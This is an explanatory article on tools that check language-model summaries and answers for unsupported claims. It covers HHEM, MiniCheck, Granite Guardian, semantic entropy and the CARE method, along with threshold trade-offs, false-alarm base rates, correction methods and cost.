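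Whether a chatbot improves accuracy depends on how often it is right and how people respond when it is not. The regression by Yazan and colleagues implies that a typical participant using the neutral chatbot chose the right answer about 73% of the time when the chatbot was right and 17% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of such questions, the person's expected accuracy is:

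> 0.73a + 0.17(1 − a)

The study had no group without a chatbot, so this comparison assumes that a person would get half the questions right alone. Using the chatbot would then improve their accuracy if it were right more than about 59% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would get 67% of the questions right. These figures come from difficult questions and would change with the task, but they show why a fairly reliable chatbot can help people on average while still leading them to wrong answers they would have avoided alone.

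The average is also a poor guide when some errors do much more harm than others. Someone comparing hotels can accept an occasional wrong answer to save an hour. A prosecutor deciding whether to continue a case against a child would have to save a great deal of time to justify not looking up the law.

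## Safeguard models that check the output

Few readers check every claim a model makes, so some products have a second model check them first. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announces one such safeguard model, gives the example of a summary of a short description of the film *Boyhood*. The description names neither the director nor the writer, but the summary says that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. Linklater did direct it but wrote it alone, so one addition is true and the other false, and the source supports neither. The safeguard model compares the summary with the source and scores it from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). HHEM-2.1 gave this summary 0.26, while an older version gave it 0.98.

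The software then compares the score with a threshold, here 0.5. The newer version would flag the summary and the older one would pass it. The developer decides whether to show flagged text with a warning, have a model rewrite it, or withhold it.

The threshold doesn't have to be 0.5. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) had a language model estimate the probability that the source supported each of 6,921 claims. Human annotators had marked unsupported text in 1,206 of these claims.

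| Flag a claim if its score is below | Unsupported claims caught | Other claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 (79%) | 1,098 (19%) |
| 0.50 | 1,035 (86%) | 1,549 (27%) |
| 0.90 | 1,098 (91%) | 2,217 (39%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 caught 146 more unsupported claims but also flagged 1,119 more of the other claims, nearly eight for each extra unsupported claim caught. That may be worthwhile for a drug leaflet but not for a restaurant guide.

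### Five ways to build a checker

HHEM is an entailment classifier. According to Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the first version started as a small general-purpose language model. Vectara trained it on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second, then on examples labelled for factual consistency. The second stage probably matters a good deal, because training on standard entailment data transferred poorly to summaries in a 2019 study by Falke and colleagues, cited in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026).

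In published examples, the first version scored "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" at about 0.003 when Wahlberg was the fan in the source, so it wasn't just matching words. But it gave 0.61 to a sentence about a man swigging alcohol in a pub, when in the source he only bought a drink in a bar. The source leaves open whether the drink was alcoholic and whether he drank it, so the sentence isn't strictly entailed, but it passes at a threshold of 0.5.

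MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024, is a small model trained on synthetic errors. For the claim "Drug X lowered blood pressure in adults over 65", for example, a larger language model writes a document in which one sentence describes who took part in the trial and another states that their blood pressure fell. The document supports the claim only if it contains both sentences, so deleting either one produces an example of an unsupported claim. The small model learns from thousands of such examples to look for support for every part of a claim. Because the claim stays the same, the model can't use its length to guess the answer, as it can in HaluEval. *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, an overview of the research, reports that a version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 at checking facts for a four-hundredth of the cost.

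IBM's Granite Guardian is a general safeguard model that also looks for other risks, such as attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. For answers based on documents, *Granite Guardian* (2024) lists three checks: context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance. Suppose someone asks whether the effect of drug X lasts a year. If the search fetched a report on drug Y, the context is irrelevant. If the answer is "yes" but the report on drug X covers only 12 weeks, the answer is ungrounded. If the answer correctly describes dizziness mentioned in the report, it is grounded but doesn't answer the question. Only the groundedness check detects unsupported statements, but the other two help a developer find which step went wrong.

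IBM has also published an add-on for one of its Granite models that rates each sentence of an answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with a separate label for sentences too short to judge.

Word-level detectors classify every word or part of a word, so a product could highlight only "safely" in "Drug X safely lowers blood pressure in adults". One such detector, LettuceDetect, was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the unsupported passages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends LettuceDetect to Danish and Icelandic.

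vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a word-level detector for software that runs language models. It flags words above a confidence of 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones into passages. An entailment model then compares each passage with the source. If the source contradicts the passage, the software reports an error, and if the source doesn't mention it, the software reports that it is unverifiable. If the source supports it, the flag disappears. The extra step is there because the word-level detector reached an F1 of only 59% by itself. It can remove false alarms but can't recover errors that the detector missed.

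Semantic entropy works without a source. The software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. In its simplest form the formula is:

> semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

In this formula, p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum is over all groups. Five answers with the same meaning give 0, a split of four to one gives 0.50, and five answers with different meanings give 1.61. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai would score 1.10, the maximum for three answers. The full method also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer.

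This makes semantic entropy suitable for checking answers that a model gives from memory. HHEM, MiniCheck, Granite Guardian's groundedness check and LettuceDetect can check such answers only if the software first fetches a document to compare them with, and a wrong or outdated document will produce a wrong verdict. But semantic entropy detects only uncertainty, so a model that has learned a false date may repeat it in all five answers and score 0.

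Some other detectors use the internal activity of the model that wrote the text. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from how sensitive that activity is to small changes. Such methods need full access to the model, which companies that sell access over the internet don't usually give.

### How accurate the checkers are

Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a detector's score depends as much on the test as on the detector. FaithBench is the clearest example, because it deliberately focuses on summaries that detectors disagree about.

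Suppose two checkers each judge 900 of 1,000 summaries correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 180 summaries, and each will be right on about 90 of those. On a test of only those 180, both would score 50%, the same as guessing, despite being right 90% of the time overall. Any two equally accurate checkers would score 50% on the cases where they disagree, because exactly one of them is right each time.

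The selection in FaithBench was less extreme. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, on summaries of the same articles by ten models. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, so some undisputed summaries remained. People then labelled the remaining summaries.

In the published version of *FaithBench* (2025), the best balanced accuracy on 750 summaries was 62.3%, achieved by RAGAS, a program that splits a summary into claims and here used GPT-4o to check them. HHEM-2.1 reached 55.3% and the best version of MiniCheck 55.2%. MiniCheck was not used to choose the summaries, so its low score suggests that they are also hard for checkers that played no part in the selection. People found them hard too, and agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance until they had discussed their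 labels.

Most of the detectors' mistakes were of the more dangerous kind, in which they passed harmful hallucinations as faithful. These made up over 70% of the errors for nine of the 13 detectors. Vectara's staff led the work, so it isn't fully independent, but the result doesn't make the company's own checker look good. FaithJudge, with its labelled examples, later reached 84% on the clearer cases.

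Checkers do much better on collections that don't select for disagreement:

| Test | Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, reported in 2025 | MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% |
| LLM-AggreFact, reported in 2025 | Granite Guardian 3.3 | 76.5% |
| LLM-AggreFact, reported in 2025 | HalluGuard-4B | 75.7% |
| TRIVIA+, 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | About 76% |
| RAGTruth, 2026 | Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | About 84% |

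The first three figures come from *HalluGuard* (2025), which introduces a small reasoning model that also explains its verdicts and is unrelated to the method of Zeng and colleagues. Its figures for MiniCheck and Granite Guardian are therefore from an independent test, though MiniCheck's creators assembled the benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. The last two figures are calculated from the precision and recall that Chen and colleagues and Mulakkayala and colleagues report. The 84% overstates the Llama detector's performance, because it comes from the best of five training runs and the test resembles the training data. One of the five runs produced no usable output.

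On TRIVIA+, the judge caught 82% of the faulty answers but also flagged about 29% of the good ones. Its F1 fell from about 71% for sources under 1,000 characters to 62% for those over 5,000 (only about two pages). The F1 of a detector that Chen and colleagues had trained on examples fell from 73% to 50%. These checkers are therefore weakest on long documents, which people most need summarised and are least able to check themselves. The judge is from 2024, and current models may handle long sources better.

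The version of a checker matters too. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.3, which the company sells, with HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download. On summaries from RAGTruth, the commercial model caught at least 76% of hallucinated outputs in every range of source length, and the free one caught at most 38%. Vectara has an obvious interest in this result, but a developer who downloads the free model shouldn't assume it works as well as the one behind Vectara's leaderboard.

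Semantic entropy did poorly on summaries in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 detectors on the output of four small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using five additional answers per question. Its AUROC was 59–66% on questions and 52–56% on summaries (50% is chance). One likely reason is that two faithful summaries of an article can include different facts, so a difference in meaning doesn't indicate an error. Even on questions, perplexity did better, at 67–76%, and it needs only one answer. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, so some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

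Scores for word-level detectors are the hardest to interpret, because people mark different boundaries for the same error. One person might mark only "1987" and another the whole phrase "opened in 1987". Belikova and Rykov scored each human annotator as if they were a detector, against the text that most of the other annotators had marked. People reached an F1 of 29% when only exact matches counted, and 65% when shared characters counted. An F1 of 59% for a program may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, though that figure comes from different data. Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that accepts any flag inside a marked passage. This is too lenient, since a detector that flagged a single letter of each error would get full marks.

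### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an unsupported statement. A checker catches 80% of these bad summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged summaries (30%) are bad, because good summaries are so much more common that even the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the bad ones. The checker is still useful. Someone who reads only the flagged summaries finds a bad one in every three or four, instead of one in 20, and 1.2% of the summaries that pass are bad, compared with 5% without the checker.

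These rates are realistic. The detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues trained caught 78% of the faulty outputs in RAGTruth and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones. But 81% of its flags were correct, because 35% of the outputs in that collection were faulty. The general formula is:

> share of flags that are correct = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of summaries that are bad, d is the share of bad ones the checker catches and f is the share of good ones it wrongly flags. With d at 80% and f at 10%, the results depend heavily on b:

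| Bad summaries | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Flags that are correct | Bad summaries among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 345 | 81% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 0.2% |

Even if a paper reports 81% precision for a checker, most of its flags may be wrong when a company uses it to check a good model's summaries, and staff may then start to ignore them. Before buying a checker, the company should have people label a sample of its own summaries to find out how many are bad.

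Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker for the same reason. In the 5% example, the checker classifies 89.5% of the summaries correctly, but a program that passed every summary would classify 95% correctly.

False flags also distort leaderboards that rely on a checker. In this example, a model with a true rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of 13.5%, and a perfect model a rate of 10%. The ranking could still be correct if the checker raises false flags equally often for all models, but it may raise them more often for some if those models reword the source more freely.

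### Correcting what the checker flags

A warning leaves the reader to find the error, so some systems try to correct it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of correcting a claim: deleting it, replacing it with the closest sentence from the source, and having a model rewrite it. They tested these on the 916 outputs that their detector had flagged, after a second model had checked each claim separately. One claim was that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison, but only the 15 years appeared in the source. Deleting the claim removed both details, while the other two methods kept the 15 years and dropped the date.

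Before accepting a new sentence, the software checked it for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source, then had the second model check it again. If no version passed, it deleted the claim. Language models from different families judged the results:

| Treatment of unsupported claims | Text kept | Still faulty, according to Qwen | Still faulty, according to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% |
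| Delete | 64% | 54% | 65% |
| Replace with source text | About 75% | 62% | 69% |
| Rewrite | 80% | 65% | 71% |

Deletion removed the most errors and the most text. A third judge, Gemma, ranked the three methods in the same order but flagged at least 94% of the outputs as faulty whatever the treatment. The judges were evidently too strict, or at least much stricter than the human annotators. Before any correction, they flagged between 74% and 98% of the outputs that people had labelled clean. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

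The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 clean outputs that the detector had wrongly flagged. Annotators had found no unsupported text in three in five of the claims the detector flagged at the threshold used. Some of the edits may have been justified, because *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators missed a substantial number of hallucinations. Others clearly did harm, such as one that replaced a sentence about a restaurant's atmosphere with one from the source that criticised its menu.

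Nobody has tested whether readers were better off with the corrected versions. Deleting an unsupported statement can easily leave out something readers need. If a summary of the drug X trial gives the wrong number of patients who stopped because of dizziness, deleting that sentence also removes the summary's only warning about dizziness.

### CARE and its statistical guarantee

Most developers choose a threshold by convention or by trying a few. CARE, Bedi and colleagues' June 2026 method for medical summaries, instead calculates the threshold from the risk a hospital is willing to accept.

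1. GPT-5 labels every sentence in a set of typical summaries as supported or unsupported.
2. GPT-5 mini, which is cheaper, rates each sentence five times. "Supported" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "unsupported" as 0, and the average is the sentence's score.
3. The software tries different thresholds and flags every sentence whose score is at or below the threshold. A summary counts as a miss if even one unsupported sentence has no flag.
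4. It chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition:

> (misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled summaries and α is the acceptable risk, which Bedi and colleagues set at 15%. With 350 summaries, the threshold may leave at most 51 misses, because (51 + 1) ÷ 351 is 14.8% and one more miss would raise the result to 15.1%. The 1 added to the misses allows for the worst case, in which the next summary is also a miss.

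The next summary is guaranteed to have at most a 15% chance of containing an unsupported sentence that isn't flagged. This guarantee holds however well or badly GPT-5 mini rates sentences, as long as the next document comes from the same population as the labelled ones. If a hospital sets its threshold on adult patients and then opens a children's ward, the guarantee doesn't cover the children. Even without such a change, the guarantee holds only on average. If a tenth of the patients have unusual records, the risk could be 60% for them and 10% for everyone else, and the average would still be 15%.

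The guarantee also applies to errors as labelled by GPT-5. When Bedi and colleagues applied the thresholds to 46 clinician-annotated documents, CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that the clinicians considered hallucinated.

A second part of CARE looks for omissions and shows the reader source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary. It guarantees, with 95% confidence, that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions stay hidden. This requires setting the thresholds for importance and absence together. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then simply added the absence threshold, the share of hidden omissions rose to between 19% and 50%.

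| Source | Summary sentences flagged | Labelled hallucinations caught | Source sentences shown | Labelled omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 24% | 83% | 26% | 90% |
| Conversations between doctor and patient | 14% | 88% | 29% | 89% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 14% | 86% | 62% | 90% |
| Biomedical articles | 8% | 86% | 72% | 92% |
| Collected notes for a discharge summary | 23% | 95% | 66% | 91% |

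Both promises held on average in all five collections. Flagging 8–24% of the sentences caught 83–95% of the labelled hallucinations, leaving far fewer sentences to check against the source. The published rates imply that between about a fifth and a half of the flags were correct, which is tolerable when a flag covers one sentence.

Searching for omissions is much less practical for long records. For a hospital stay, CARE showed 62% of the source, or about 71 sentences, next to a 17-sentence summary. It showed this much mainly because GPT-5 had labelled almost half of the record as important and missing, and no checker can find all of that without showing a lot of text. False alarms mattered less, since about 70% of the sentences shown were omissions according to GPT-5's labels. A doctor who really needs that much of the record may be better off with a longer summary.

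A guarantee also doesn't make a weak checker useful. When a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, did the rating for two of the collections, CARE could meet its guarantee on hallucinations only by flagging every sentence. The same level of risk can therefore involve very different amounts of work, depending on the checker.

In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries, some with CARE and some without. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. Without CARE, the clinicians highlighted 50% of the omissions. With it, they or the software highlighted 79%, but this counts every omission that CARE displayed, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians' own share rose only to 60%, which could be chance. They were about as likely to edit a hallucinated sentence whether or not it was flagged, and an automatic check found that their edits reduced omissions by similar amounts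 with and without CARE. The trial therefore shows that CARE can show doctors more omissions, but not yet that it improves the edited summary.

### Cost and delay

Small checkers are fast enough to run on every output. Vectara reports that its HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card to check about 3,000 words, while RAGAS took up to 35 seconds with a 2023 version of GPT-4. These figures come from the seller and the models are now old, but a large judge model that checks many claims will still be slower than a small classifier.

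Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. A product that checks the whole answer before displaying it keeps the reader waiting, and one that checks afterwards may flag a sentence the reader has already acted on. Timing matters less for a discharge summary that a doctor will read the next morning.

Methods that generate several answers need more computation. With five additional answers, semantic entropy produces about six times as much text as answering once, and then has to compare the answers. Li and colleagues found that methods needing less computation often approached or exceeded the accuracy of those that repeat answers, though repetition was more worthwhile for reasoning and programming tasks. CARE's five ratings per sentence also add to the computation. Bedi and colleagues estimate that it costs $0.87 per document for the longest records, mostly for deciding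 which source sentences are important. A hospital might easily accept that for a discharge summary, but a free search engine couldn't spend that much on every answer.

Developers should also retest a checker after each update to its underlying model. When Vectara tested GPT-4 as a judge with the same prompt as an earlier study, its precision and recall were almost the reverse of those in that study. The company suspects that updates to the model were responsible. If so, an update can make a cautious judge permissive even when the developer changes nothing.

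### Errors that the writer and the checker share

In the example of 1,000 summaries, the checker missed 10 of the 50 bad ones. That assumes it catches this writer's errors as often as it caught errors in testing. If the two models have similar weaknesses, it might catch only half, and 25 bad summaries would get through. For example, if the writer replaces the hospital leaflet's paracetamol limit with the usual 4 grams, a checker that has learned the same figure may be more likely to accept it.

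Vectara calls this an "echo chamber" and presents a classifier that it sells as the solution, but independent evidence also suggests that the problem is real. Chen and colleagues found that a judge's F1 was 93% against labels that a language model had produced with almost the same prompt, but 69% against human labels for the same answers. A high score against machine-made labels can therefore mostly measure agreement between similar models.

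CARE has the same weakness, because GPT-5 supplies the labels and GPT-5 mini the scores. Bedi and colleagues tested what would happen if GPT-5 missed the same hallucinations as GPT-5 mini. For discharge summaries, the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%, almost twice the promised maximum. Having clinicians label the documents would avoid this problem but take more of their time. Using a checker from another company should help somewhat, but Zhao and colleagues found when they combined judges that models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

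### Improving the writer instead

Developers can also improve the model that writes the text. *TrueBrief* (2026), for example, aims to make small models, mostly with up to 3 billion parameters, summarise more faithfully. Developers can similarly train a model that answers from memory to abstain when it is unsure.

Suppose a developer improves a summarising model so that 2.5% of its summaries are bad instead of 5%. Without a checker, 25 bad summaries in every 1,000 reach readers, with no false alarms. If the developer keeps the original model and adds the checker, only 10 get through unflagged, but staff have to handle 135 flags. With both the improved model and the checker, 5 get through, and staff handle about 118 flags, of which only 17% are correct. As the summarising model improves, staff therefore have to read more false alarms for each error they find.

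Which option is better depends on what happens to flagged text. If a doctor reviews every summary, flags can point out the doubtful sentences with little extra work. If the product withholds flagged summaries, the checker in this example blocks 95 good ones along with 40 bad ones, and it may be better to improve the model that writes the summaries.

The case for improving the model that writes the summary is stronger for omissions. Detailed instructions on what to include eliminated the major omissions in one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, whereas CARE had to show doctors most of a long record to find what a summary had left out. Telling a model to list every drug allergy is easier than having a second model work out afterwards which of several hundred missing sentences mattered.
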